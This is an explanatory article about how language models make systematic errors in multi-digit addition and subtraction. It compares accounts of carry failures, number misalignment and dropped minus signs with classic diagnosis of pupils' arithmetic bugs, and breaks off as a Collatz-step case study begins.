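Models with similar error totals can have different weaknesses. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. Across all the models, 9,347 answers fit only the close-carry rule and 8,081 fit only the misalignment rule. Some of the remaining errors were runaway answers, which were at least 50 percent longer than the correct answer.

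The two kinds of error also differ in digit distance. For sums of 40 to 80 digits, most models' errors formed two peaks, one at a few digit changes and one at many. Close carries made up much of the first peak, since a wrong carry usually leaves most of the answer intact. Misalignments made up much of the second, since a shift pairs nearly every digit with the wrong digit. An average digit distance would fall between the peaks and describe few of the errors.

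### Shifts and three-digit tokens

If a model with three-digit tokens paired each token with the neighbour of the correct one, we would expect a shift of three places. This was the most common shift in Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, while the models with single-digit tokens usually shifted numbers by one place.

GPT-5 was also significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. A 30-digit number becomes ten three-digit tokens, but a 31-digit number ends with a token that holds a single digit. Bie and colleagues used Fourier analysis to study how often each model misaligned numbers of different lengths. They found a pattern that repeats every three digits in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in the models with single-digit tokens.

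Three-digit tokens are unlikely to be the basic cause of misalignment, because the models with single-digit tokens tended to make more of these errors. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help a model keep track of its position in a number, and that mixing tokens of different lengths reduces this benefit.

In all the models except GPT-5, the second number nearly always moved to the right relative to the first, which is the same as adding zeros to the end of the first number. Bie and colleagues suggest this may be because people often write the longer number first when they add numbers of different lengths. A model that had learned this habit might treat the first number as longer even when both have the same length.

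### Newer models

These results are for models from 2025, except GPT-4o, which is from 2024. No one appears to have published the same classification for their successors. The nearest equivalent is *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), which tests GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on 44 combinations of task and number format and compares shorter inputs with longer ones.

| Model | Exactly right, shorter inputs | Exactly right, longer inputs |
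|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Long numbers still caused trouble unless the model reasoned at length, which took Gemini 3 about 21 times as many tokens. But Ni combines addition with tasks such as counting digits and converting between formats, so the scores don't show whether these models still miss close carries or shift numbers.

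### Carries that fail independently

The close-carry rule identifies where errors occur, but several processes could produce them. The simplest possibility is that a model gets each close carry wrong with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and makes no other mistakes. It then gets a sum with *n* close carries right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a sum with 15 close carries, the chance of a correct answer is 74 percent if *p* is 2 percent and 46 percent if *p* is 5 percent.

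Bie and colleagues tested this account on sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. They kept only the sums that a model either got right or answered with a close-carry error, and chose *p* to match the model's overall error rate. They then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. If the failures are independent, the chance of *i* successes followed by a failure is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ.

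The counts were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry than the formula predicts, which fits with accuracy generally improving towards the units digit.

This test is good evidence that one wrong carry doesn't depend much on the others, but much weaker evidence that all close carries are equally difficult. If half of them never failed and the other half failed 10 percent of the time, with the two kinds in random order, the number of successes before the first failure would follow the same distribution as if every close carry failed 5 percent of the time. Showing that some close carries are harder than others requires comparing sums with different digits in and beyond the column that may carry.

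### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel and colleagues propose a more specific reason for failure. In their account, a model produces each digit by adding the digits in that column and uses only the raw sum of the next column to the right to predict the carry. The model gets the carry right when that raw sum settles it and guesses otherwise.

When a model adds two numbers, the next column's raw sum determines the carry unless that sum is 9. Adding more numbers allows larger carries, so more raw sums leave the carry uncertain. With four numbers, the carry into that column can be anything from 0 to 3, so a raw sum of 28 could become anything from 28 to 31, and the carry out could be 2 or 3.

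For *k* numbers, *t* as the next column's raw sum and *k* − 1 as the largest possible incoming carry, the rule calculates two candidates:

- *t* divided by 10, rounded down
- *t* + *k* − 1 divided by 10, rounded down

If the two differ, the model picks one at random. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this would give the correct first digit 97.4 percent of the time with two numbers and 87.8 percent with four. They assume all possible raw sums are equally likely, but 9 is the most common sum of two random digits and occurs 10 percent of the time. When *k* numbers with random digits are added, the next raw sum leaves the carry uncertain with probability (*k* − 1)/10, for *k* up to ten. The rule's accuracy is therefore 95 percent for two numbers, 85 percent for four and 55 percent for ten.

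The published version of the study covers Mistral-7B, Llama 3 and two Gemma 2 models. Mistral and Gemma's first-digit accuracy fell roughly as the rule predicts when they added more numbers, but it was lower than predicted with about eight or more. With two numbers, Gemma-2-9B got the first digit right 98.8 percent of the time, better than the rule allows on either calculation.

A more direct test used five sets of 100 sums with different carries. The table shows how often each model wrote the correct hundreds digit.

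| Type of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, and the tens digits don't add up to 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| The units carry, but the tens don't | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| The tens digits carry by themselves | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| The tens digits add up to 9, and the units carry | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
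| The tens digits add up to 9, and the units don't carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The models had trouble where the rule predicts, but they did too well on the difficult sums for the rule to be the whole explanation. In both of the last two rows, the tens digits add up to 9, so a model that uses no digits to the right of the tens is equally likely to add a carry in either row. If it adds a carry 70 percent of the time, it gets 70 percent of the sums right in the first of these rows and 30 percent in the second. Under the rule, the two accuracies should always add up to about 100 percent.

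They actually add up to 148 percent for Mistral, 143 percent for Gemma-2-2B and 174 percent for Gemma-2-9B. With 100 sums of each kind, chance could easily move the total by 10 points, but not by 40. The models must have had some information about the units digits.

Llama-3-8B made almost no such errors on three-digit sums, because it writes the whole answer as one token. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave it six-digit sums, whose answers take two tokens. Accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply when the carry into that digit started two columns away. The larger Llama-3-70B got this digit right in 79 percent of sums without carries, 67 percent when the next column produced the carry itself, and 48 percent when the carry came from further away. Ordinary carries also lowered its accuracy, so the difference between the two kinds of carry was less clear than in the smaller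 models.

An intervention inside Gemma-2-9B confirmed that the model uses the next column to the right when it produces a digit. The researchers took the activity of the neurons associated with the tens from sums such as 347 + 482 = 829, whose tens carry, and used it to replace the same neurons' activity in sums such as 347 + 231 = 578, whose tens don't. The probability of the original hundreds digit fell by about 50 percentage points, and the probability of the next higher digit rose by about 49. The result doesn't rule out that the model also uses columns further to the right.

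### A noisy estimate of the carry

Wen and colleagues suggest that a model does use the more distant columns, but only roughly. They define the carry potential, Φ, as the total that all the columns to the right contribute to a column. If *r*₁ is the raw sum of the next column to the right, *r*₂ that of the one after it, and so on, then

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

For the hundreds digit of 478 + 356, the raw sums are 12 in the tens and 14 in the units, so Φ = 1.2 + 0.14 = 1.34. Adding the last two digits of each number, 78 + 56 = 134, and dividing by 100 gives the same result more easily. The whole part, 1, is the true carry into the hundreds.

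In this account, which Wen and colleagues call noisy quantization, the model estimates Φ with a random error and rounds the estimate down to a whole number. When Φ is 1.34, a small error doesn't change the result. When Φ is 0.99, an estimate 0.01 too high produces a false carry, and when Φ is 1.00, any estimate even slightly too low misses a real one.

The errors in the estimate follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of a wrong carry is

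*Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ),

where *Q*(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is greater than *z*. The first term covers lost carries and the second covers extra ones. On a graph of error rate against Φ, the curve is high near whole numbers and almost flat at the bottom between them, so Wen and colleagues call it a bathtub.

The close carries in *AI-rithmetic* fit this scheme. The next column sums to 9 exactly when Φ is at least 0.9 but below 1, and to 10 exactly when Φ is at least 1 but below 1.1. A close carry is therefore a carry potential within about 0.1 of the threshold.

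Wen and colleagues fitted the curve to Qwen3-4B's errors on sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so earlier mistakes could not affect the result. The best fit had σ ≈ 0.05 and accounted for 80 percent of the variation in error rate across values of Φ (R² = 0.80). The fit used only off-by-one errors, which made up 93 percent of the errors in one sample of 705.

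The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B, with σ of about 0.05 on twelve-digit numbers, and in Gemma-3-4B, with σ of about 0.07. In Qwen3-4B, σ grew to 0.12 when the model added four numbers and to 0.25 when it added five. The first and last digits of the answer did not follow the usual curve. Multiplication did not follow it either. For Bolton and colleagues' two-digit products, the best-fitting curve fit the data worse than a flat line (R² = −1.74).

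One-column lookahead also produces errors near whole numbers, so the bathtub shape alone doesn't rule it out. When three random numbers are added, lookahead with random guessing would give an error rate of about 45 percent at a potential of 0.95, while noisy quantization with σ = 0.05 gives 16 percent. The height and width of the peaks could therefore distinguish the two accounts, but Wen and colleagues fitted only their own.

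### Reading and moving the carry inside Qwen3-4B

Wen and colleagues also trained small probes on Qwen3-4B's final layer, just before the model wrote the fifth digit of the answer. The probes could read several quantities from the same internal state.

| Quantity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model was about to write | 98.8% |
| Last digit of the raw sum | 98.6% |
| Incoming carry | 96.8% |
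| Correct digit | 94.9% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.1% |

The whole-number carry was easier to read than the potential, so these results don't by themselves favour a continuous estimate. A second experiment gives better evidence that carries are the weak point. The researchers calculated each digit from the two probe readings, the raw sum and the carry, and then replaced one reading at a time with its true value. With the true carry, 96.0 percent of the digits were correct, compared with 90.5 percent with the true raw sum. The model itself wrote about 86 percent of the digits correctly. It evidently added the digits within a column more reliably than it determined the carry.

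The researchers then tried to change the carry directly. They took columns whose raw sum ends in 3, where a carry of 1 gives the digit 4 and a carry of 2 gives 5. They used the difference between the average internal states for these two cases as the direction in which to push the model. For four examples, they report how hard they had to push.

| Carry potential | Correct digit | Model's digit | Approximate push that changed the digit |
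|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | +0.5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | +0.3 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |

The two wrong answers had potentials close to 2 and changed more easily than the correct ones, as noisy quantization predicts. But the direction also runs from states that produce a 4 to states that produce a 5, so a push along it in the final layer could change the digit even if the model never estimated a carry potential. A stronger test would push an earlier layer in the same direction for columns with other raw sums and check whether every digit rises by one.

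### A test that separates the three accounts

The three accounts imply different error rates for sums in which the next column has a raw sum of 9. The rate is *p* if carries fail independently and 50 percent under one-column lookahead, regardless of the digits after that column. Under noisy quantization, the rate depends on those digits.

The table gives the predicted error rate for the hundreds digit. The noisy quantization figures are illustrative because they use σ = 0.05, which Wen and colleagues fitted on sums of three numbers.

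| Sum | Raw sum of the tens | Carry potential | Independent failures | One-column lookahead | Noisy quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 + 340 = 590 | 9 | 0.90 | *p* | 50% | 2% |
| 253 + 346 = 599 | 9 | 0.99 | *p* | 50% | 42% |
| 254 + 346 = 600 | 9 | 1.00 | *p* | 50% | 50% |
| 259 + 349 = 608 | 9 | 1.08 | *p* | 50% | 5% |
| 249 + 349 = 598 | 8 | 0.98 | *p* | 0% | 34% |
| 261 + 340 = 601 | 10 | 1.01 | *p* | 0% | 42% |

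The simplest comparison is between the first two rows. With 100 sums of each kind, noisy quantization predicts about 2 errors in the first row and 42 in the second, while the other accounts predict about the same number in both. The last two rows distinguish independent failures from lookahead. All six sums are close carries by Bie and colleagues' rule, but in the last two the raw sum of the tens alone determines the carry.

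The contrast depends on σ. If σ is only 0.02 for sums of two numbers, the predicted error rate is almost 0 at 0.90 and 31 percent at 0.99. If it is 0.25, as in sums of five numbers, the rates are 34 and 48 percent, and telling the accounts apart would take many more sums, so it is best to add only two numbers.

A test should use longer numbers, since a model may have memorised a sum like 250 + 340. The digits at the end could also make a sum easier for reasons unrelated to carrying, especially if they are zeros. To control for this, the test can include the same endings after a column with a raw sum of 5. No account predicts a wrong carry there, so any difference in accuracy must come from something other than carrying. The model should have single-digit tokens and answer without written working.

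Baeumel and colleagues' five sets of sums already give a partial answer. If the digits within each set are random, noisy quantization with σ = 0.05 predicts 68 percent accuracy when the tens digits add up to 9 and the units carry, and 76 percent when the units don't carry. The three models scored 68 to 94 percent in the first case and 71 to 80 percent in the second. The predictions are much closer to these scores than the 50 percent expected from guessing, even though the value of σ came from a different model and task.

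The sums in which the tens digits produce a carry by themselves fit lookahead better than noisy quantization. In some of these sums, the tens digits add up to exactly 10, which puts the carry potential close to 1. Because of these cases, noisy quantization predicts two or three errors per 100 sums over the whole set, while lookahead predicts none. The three models made only one error in 300 sums. They may determine the carry from the next column alone whenever possible, and use a rough estimate of the remaining columns only when that column's raw sum is 9.

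### Why an off-by-one digit fits both pictures

A model that follows the digitwise algorithm but loses a carry writes a digit that is 1 too low. A model that adds the digits in the current column exactly, but uses a magnitude heuristic for everything to the right, can write the same wrong digit if it estimates the carry potential slightly too low. An off-by-one digit alone therefore doesn't show whether the model calculated the carry or estimated it.

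The digits after the first wrong one can help identify the cause of an error. Baeumel and colleagues noticed that when a model started its answer to 246 + 155 = 401 with 3 instead of 4, it tended to write 391 rather than 301. They took this as a sign that the model was keeping the total close to the correct one. But losing the carry from the units also gives 391, so a model could make this error without any sense of the total's size. For 256 + 142 = 398, models that started with 4 tended to write 400. An extra carry from the units would have given 408, so rounding up explains this error better.

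One of Wen and colleagues' examples looks similar. The correct total of three twelve-digit numbers was 1,315,288,899,060, but Qwen3-4B wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The first wrong digit is the 9 in the millions place, where the carry potential was 0.899. If the only mistake had been an extra carry into that column, the following 899 would have stayed the same and the answer would have been a million too high. The model wrote 000 instead, so its answer was only 101,000 too high.

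A network that eventually learns exact addition can still show graded carry errors during training. Wen and colleagues also examined the small addition transformers described earlier, which resolve carries digit by digit once fully trained. A partly trained network had the same bathtub-shaped error curve as the language models. In the fully trained one, the internal states for different digits were more clearly separated. The curve may therefore come from a digit-by-digit algorithm that the network has not finished learning, as well as from a lasting reliance on estimates.

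## Checking whether a faulty procedure gives exactly the same answer

In the 1970s, a pupil added 2,975 and 1,828 and got 3,191 instead of 4,803. Whenever a column added up to 10 or more, he wrote down the 1 that he should have carried and left out the units digit. From the right, the columns are 5 + 8 = 13, 7 + 2 = 9, 9 + 8 = 17 and 2 + 1 = 3, so he wrote 1, 9, 1 and 3. Judged only by its distance from the correct total, his answer looks like a guess, because it is a third too low and every digit is wrong. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) reports that his teacher had thought for much of the school year that his errors were random.

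### Subtraction as a network of small skills

To find such bugs by computer, Brown and Burton broke arithmetic down into a network of small procedures, each linked to the ones it uses. The procedure for subtraction uses others that line up the numbers, work through the columns, borrow, and look up the difference between two digits. They also wrote faulty versions of these procedures, two or three for each on average. Their program replaces a correct procedure with a faulty one, works through the pupil's problems, and checks whether its answers match the pupil's. Because different skills share some procedures, one faulty procedure can explain errors in several skills. For example, the pupil above also wrote the carried digit in place of the units digit when he multiplied.

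In one common subtraction bug, the pupil always takes the smaller digit in a column from the larger, even when the smaller digit is on top.

| Problem | Correct answer | Columns under the bug, from the left | Answer under the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 − 28 | 115 | 1, 4 − 2, 8 − 3 | 125 |
| 15,300 − 9,522 | 5,778 | 1, 9 − 5, 5 − 3, 2 − 0, 2 − 0 | 14,222 |

The bug gives the correct answer to 486 − 253, where the top digit is larger in every column. The second problem in the table reveals much more because four of its columns need a borrow. Brown and colleagues list more than 20 different answers that subtraction bugs produce for it.

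Brown and Burton's 1978 paper covers about 1,300 pupils and 20,000 test items. Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, summarises the results for 1,325 pupils who each did 15 subtractions. For more than 20 percent of the pupils, a single bug reproduced every answer on the sheet. For another 20 percent, a bug's answers were close to the pupil's but not identical. Schoenfeld doesn't say how many pupils made no mistakes, so these figures don't show what share of the pupils who made mistakes the program could diagnose. *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, a 1992 article, reports that programs of this kind failed for about half of the children they analysed.

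Even so, a diagnosis can be much more informative than a score. On the same test, 107 pupils had a bug in borrowing from zero and missed all six problems that required it. They had trouble with only that step, although their scores of 60 percent suggested a general weakness in subtraction.

### Why a diagnosis can fail

A pupil can have more than one bug at a time. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, describes a pupil who skipped over zeros when borrowing and also wrote 4 for 4 − 4. The first bug predicts 98 for 305 − 117, where the correct answer is 188, but it predicts the correct answer, 198, for 315 − 117. Only the second bug explains why the pupil answered 24 to 34 − 14.

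Researchers who combine bugs must also define each one precisely. In 306 − 138, the first bug leaves 1 − 1 in the hundreds column. If the pupil had applied the second bug there too, the answer would have been 178, but it was 78. A program that reproduces this pupil's answers therefore needs an exception to the second bug for the leftmost column.

The number of bug combinations grows quickly. With DEBUGGY, a later diagnostic program by Burton, researchers found 76 subtraction bugs in the work of thousands of pupils. These form 2,850 pairs and 70,300 sets of three, although some bugs can't occur together. Testing so many combinations takes little computer time, but each one adds a chance of an accidental match.

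Two bugs can also give the same answer. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one will answer 140 − 21 with 121. So will a pupil who believes that 0 − 1 is 1 but otherwise borrows correctly. The two pupils give different answers to 143 − 28, where the first answers 125 and the second correctly answers 115.

Brown and colleagues built a game called BUGGY to teach this kind of diagnosis. The computer plays a pupil with a hidden bug, and the players choose problems for it to answer. One team started from the example 17 + 5 = 13 and tried similar problems. They decided the pupil was adding the carried digit to the units digit (7 + 5 = 12, and 1 + 2 = 3). This rule explained the first example but failed on a new problem. Adding all the digits of both numbers explains all three answers in the table.

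| Problem | Computer's answer | Team's first theory | Sum of all the digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 5 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 21 + 39 | 15 | 51 | 15 |
| 51 + 1,707 | 21 | 1,758 | 21 |

The game accepts a diagnosis only if the players can predict the pupil's answers to five new problems. Where possible, the game includes three problems that the bug gets wrong and two that the bug gets right.

A pupil who follows a faulty procedure but slips on 5 percent of problems has only a 46 percent chance of completing 15 problems without a slip, so a program that requires every answer to match would miss more than half of such pupils. Allowing a few exceptions catches more of them but makes accidental matches more likely.

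VanLehn reports that bugs appear and disappear over short periods, often without any teaching in between. But *MalruleLib* (2026), a collection of pupils' misconceptions written as programs, cites research that found misconceptions to be remarkably stable. Both findings can be true if a pupil's underlying misunderstanding lasts longer than the particular procedure it leads to.

### Predicting which bugs can occur

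A list of observed bugs doesn't explain why pupils develop those bugs and not others. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) propose that a pupil with an incomplete procedure follows it until reaching a step that seems impossible, then improvises a way to continue, called a repair.

To predict bugs from this idea, they wrote the correct subtraction method as 12 rules. They then removed a rule and applied a small set of general repairs wherever the remaining rules got stuck. For example, without the rule that says when to borrow, the procedure for 527 − 164 (correct answer 363) gets stuck at 2 − 6 in the tens column.

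| Repair | What happens at 2 − 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the step | The tens digit stays blank | 4_3 |
| Give up | The answer ends there | 3 |
| Swap the two digits | 6 − 2 = 4 | 443 |
| Go back to counting | Taking 6 things from 2 leaves none | 403 |

All four are known bugs. Other rules can disappear without causing an impasse. If the pupil changes a zero to 9 when borrowing but then forgets to borrow from the next column, the procedure runs to the end and gives 179 for 207 − 128, instead of 79.

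The theory also has to avoid predicting procedures that no pupil would use, which Brown and VanLehn call star-bugs. One example borrows correctly from a zero but not from any other digit, which is implausible because pupils learn the ordinary case first. The theory therefore doesn't allow the rule for the ordinary case to be removed on its own. It also rejects repairs that leave a gap inside the answer. This excludes a star-bug, but also the bug in the first row of the table, which pupils do have. In Brown and VanLehn's examples, removing one of three rules and applying these four repairs produced 11 procedures, 8 of which were observed bugs.

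The theory's explanation for bugs that come and go is that a pupil who still lacks the same rule tries a different repair, which replaces one bug with another. VanLehn (1985), in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, reports that a 1982 study found such changes within a short time and confirmed many of the theory's other predictions. But Brown and VanLehn acknowledged that removing rules did not account for all the incomplete procedures they needed, and did not claim that pupils had learned and then forgotten those rules.

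It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. A child who is stuck might plausibly make these repairs, but there is no particular reason to expect a network to do the same. The more useful idea is to derive the candidate procedures from a few general principles, because it is too easy to explain any wrong answer by inventing a new procedure for it.

### Inferring a procedure automatically

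Brown and Burton's program can find only bugs that someone has already described. In *Automatic Diagnosis of Students’ Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018) developed a system that instead takes basic skills and searches for an incorrect way to combine them that gives the pupil's answers.

In a test on data from about 300 pupils, the system reproduced 86 percent of the answers that contained clear systematic mistakes. About 13 percent of the answers contained such mistakes, so the system reproduced about 11 percent of all answers. In a further check, 77 percent of the results at least partly reproduced a known misconception, and 53 percent matched one exactly.

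The difference between 86 and 53 percent matters because reproducing an answer is easier than identifying the method behind it. A system that can combine skills freely may find several procedures that give the same answers. Some that match no known misconception may be real discoveries, while others may fit by accident. Feldman and colleagues also report, based on data from 29 participants, that the system could demonstrate a faulty procedure to an educator as successfully as a human expert did. Such demonstrations make the procedures easier to check, but they don't show that the pupils used them.

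### Testing a language model's answers

The same method works for language models in four steps.

1. Write each candidate procedure as a program that takes the numbers in a problem and returns an answer.
2. Run all the programs on a large set of problems and choose those on which their answers differ.
3. Give these problems to the model and look for a program whose answers match the model's digit for digit.
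4. Use that program to predict the model's answers to new problems, and then test the predictions.

The Python program below implements the bug that subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. It assumes that the first number has at least as many digits as the second.

```python
def smaller_from_larger(a, b):
    top = str(a)
    bottom = str(b).zfill(len(top))
    digits = [abs(int(x) - int(y)) for x, y in zip(top, bottom)]
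    return int("".join(str(d) for d in digits))
```

The program adds zeros to the front of the second number until both are the same length, so 28 becomes 028. It then takes the difference in each column, ignoring its sign, and joins the resulting digits. For 143 and 28 it returns 125. Writing the procedure as a program settles what happens in unusual columns, which a description in words can leave unclear.

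Candidate faulty procedures can come from studies of children or from what is known about the models, such as their tendency to misalign long numbers. For an iterative calculation, a candidate might be a program that repeats a step the wrong number of times.

The second step matters most. Suppose a model adds 478 and 356 and answers 934 instead of 834. This looks like a fault in a single digit, but one of the addition bugs that Brown and colleagues describe gives exactly the same answer. A child who counts carries on their fingers may forget to fold them back down, and so add each carry again in every later column. The units give 14, so the child writes 4 and holds up one finger. The tens give 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so the child writes 3 and holds up a second finger. The hundreds give 4 + 3 + 2 = 9.

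Two other simple procedures also give 934.

| Candidate procedure | 478 + 356 = 834 | 267 + 158 = 425 | 321 + 456 = 777 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never clears the carry | 934 | 525 | 777 |
| Always adds 1 too many in the hundreds | 934 | 525 | 877 |
| Reads every 4 as a 5 | 934 | 425 | 877 |

Only the second and third problems can distinguish the three procedures, partly because some of the predicted answers are correct. A model that answers 934, 525 and 777 fits only the first procedure, and its last answer is correct. Testing a procedure only on the model's errors would discard that answer as evidence.

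A program can search for such problems. *WatChat* (2024) describes a system that does this for misconceptions about the programming language JavaScript. It looks for a short test where a person with one particular misconception would expect a certain output, whatever other known misconceptions they had. A simple test for the belief that an empty list counts as false is a poor one, because a different misconception leads to the same expected output. The system can find a better test and guarantee that no other combination of misconceptions in its collection would give the same result. The guarantee doesn't cover misconceptions missing from the collection.

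*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies a similar idea to algebra. When several faulty rules fit a pupil's answer, it proposes a follow-up problem on which the rules give different answers, if one exists. According to the paper, finding the one rule that still fits doesn't establish that the pupil reasoned that way. The same applies to a language model, because a network can produce the same answers as a program by a different calculation.

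### How accidental matches add up

If *K* candidates each have a probability *p* of matching any one wrong answer by chance, and the errors are independent, the expected number of candidates that match all *m* errors by chance is

*K* × *pᵐ*.

If all wrong three-digit answers were equally likely, *p* would be 1/899 for a candidate that gives a wrong three-digit answer. But wrong answers and the answers from most faulty procedures both tend to be similar to the correct one, which makes *p* larger. The table uses *p* = 1/20, on the assumption that each error has only 20 plausible values.

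| Candidates | 1 error | 2 errors | 3 errors | 4 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.013 | 0.0006 |
| 2,926 | 146 | 7.3 | 0.37 | 0.018 |

The last row covers DEBUGGY's 76 bugs and all their pairs. In a collection of that size, a match on one error means nothing, and a match on three could easily be an accident. A system that builds procedures from smaller parts may search far more candidates. Out of a million, on average about 0.3 would match five errors by chance, and about 0.02 would match six.

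In practice, *p* differs between candidates. A procedure that makes small changes to the correct answer is more likely to match by chance than one that gives 71214 for 478 + 356. For a more realistic estimate, researchers can shuffle the model's wrong answers among similar problems, test every candidate against the shuffled answers, and count how often the best one does as well as the best one did on the real answers.

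Testing a candidate on new problems largely removes the effect of the collection's size. Once a researcher has chosen one candidate, the others no longer matter, and the chance that it matches four new errors by accident is *p*⁴, or 1 in 160,000 if *p* is 1/20. The rival procedures must still give different answers on the new problems, because otherwise a wrong procedure that agrees with the right one will also pass.

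A prediction should count as an exact match only if every digit agrees with the model's answer, but a procedure need not match every answer to be accepted. A model that follows a procedure on 90 percent of problems has only a 12 percent chance of following it on all of 20 new ones, but a 96 percent chance of following it on at least 16. Setting the threshold in advance at 16 matches out of 20 therefore allows for slips, and getting that many matches by accident is still extremely unlikely.

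### Dropped minus signs

A simple faulty procedure explains many subtraction errors in language models. Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight pretrained models in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*. These models had been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Several subtracted almost perfectly when the answer was positive. When the answer was negative and the prompt contained no solved examples, accuracy was below 15 percent for every model except Qwen3-14B, which scored 64 percent.

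The researchers then rescored the answers, ignoring the minus sign. The difference between the two scores shows how often a model wrote the right number without its sign, such as 115 instead of −115 for 28 − 143. Dividing this difference by the error rate gives the share of wrong answers that were wrong only because the sign was missing.

| Model | Numbers in the problems | Share explained, no solved examples | Share explained, five solved examples |
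|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 to 9 | 24% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0 to 9 | 32% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 to 9 | 34% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 to 9 | 22% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 to 999 | 28% | 82% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 to 999 | 49% | 91% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0 to 999 | 95% | 99% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0 to 999 | 96% | 94% |

Without solved examples, a dropped sign explains nearly all the errors of the two OLMo models but less than half of the errors of the other six. Some of the lower figures are close to chance. The Gemma and Qwen3 models had only 45 different problems with negative answers, and in 9 of these the two digits differ by 1, so a model that always answered 1 would seem to have dropped the sign 20 percent of the time. An accidental match is much less likely for numbers up to 999.

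With five solved examples in the prompt, the dropped minus sign explains most errors in every model. Gemma-2-9B got the magnitude right 96 percent of the time, but never with the minus sign. The examples made its errors much more regular without making any more of its answers correct. The procedure that best describes a model's answers can change with the prompt even though the model's weights don't, so a diagnosis applies to a model with a particular type of prompt.

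A dropped minus sign looks like a serious error when measured by distance. For 28 − 143, answering 115 instead of −115 is off by 230, twice the size of the correct answer, although adding one character would correct it. A dropped sign is also easy to distinguish here from the bug that subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which gives 125, but on single-digit problems the two procedures always give the same answer.

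But some explanations can't be separated by choosing different numbers. Given 28 − 143, a model might calculate −115 and fail to write the sign, or it might swap the numbers and calculate 143 − 28. Both give 115, and they agree on every problem of this type. In one of two other approaches, Jobanputra and colleagues rewrote the problems in the form −143 + 28 and found the same weakness, which suggests that the difficulty lies with negative answers rather than with the order of the numbers.

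They also trained simple probes to predict the sign of the answer from the last layer of three of the models. The probes were right more than 99 percent of the time, so the information was available just before the model wrote its answer. But the sign depends only on which of the two numbers is larger, so this doesn't show that the model had calculated a negative number. Also, for Gemma and Qwen3 there were only 90 different pairs of digits, few enough that a probe might learn many of them individually.

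Instruction-trained versions of the same models got 88 to 100 percent of the negative answers right. Jobanputra and colleagues suggest that this training included similar problems, and they found some in the data for OLMo-2. However, they let these versions write up to 500 tokens, compared with 20 for the pretrained models, so writing out their working may account for some of the improvement.

### Base-ten answers to problems in another base

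A model may also use a procedure that is correct for a different kind of problem. In base nine, a column carries when its sum reaches 9 instead of 10. If a model is asked to add in base nine but adds in base ten, a program can predict its errors exactly.

| Sum in base nine | Correct answer | Base-ten answer | How the error looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 + 23 | 37 | 37 | No error |
| 45 + 27 | 73 | 72 | One digit is 1 too low |
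| 58 + 67 | 136 | 125 | Two digits are 1 too low |
| 36 + 43 | 80 | 79 | The answer contains a 9 |

In the base-nine sum 45 + 27, the units add up to twelve, which is one nine with 3 left over. The correct units digit is therefore 3, but base-ten addition gives 2. The resulting answer, 72 instead of 73, is a near miss and a single-digit substitution, and it could easily be mistaken for a slightly low estimate. A lost carry would give 63.

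If every column in a base-nine sum adds up to less than 9, the problem can't show whether a model added in base ten, because both bases give the same answer. The most useful problems have a column that adds up to exactly 9, such as 36 + 43. The correct base-nine answer is 80, but adding in base ten gives 79, which contains a digit that doesn't exist in base nine. A model that got the total slightly wrong but wrote it in base nine wouldn't produce a 9, so frequent 9s in just those columns would be strong evidence that the model was adding in base ten.

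## A case worked through: transformers that learn Collatz steps

A model that has to repeat a step until some condition holds can go wrong by repeating it too few times. *Transformers Know More Than They Can Tell*, by François Charton and Ashvni Narayanan (November 2025), reports errors of this kind in transformers trained on Collatz steps. For most of the models, a short rule predicts which problems the model will get wrong and roughly what it will answer.

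### The long Collatz step

A Collatz sequence starts from any positive whole number. An even number is followed by half of it, and an odd number *n* by 3*n* + 1. Mathematicians conjecture that every sequence reaches 1, but nobody has proved it. Because 3*n* + 1 is always even when *n* is odd, one can combine this step with the halving that follows and go straight from *n* to (3*n* + 1)/2.

The long Collatz step starts from an odd number and runs two loops.

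1. Replace *n* with (3*n* + 1)/2 until the result is even. The number of these upward steps is *k*.
2. Halve the result until it is odd. The number of halvings is *k*′.

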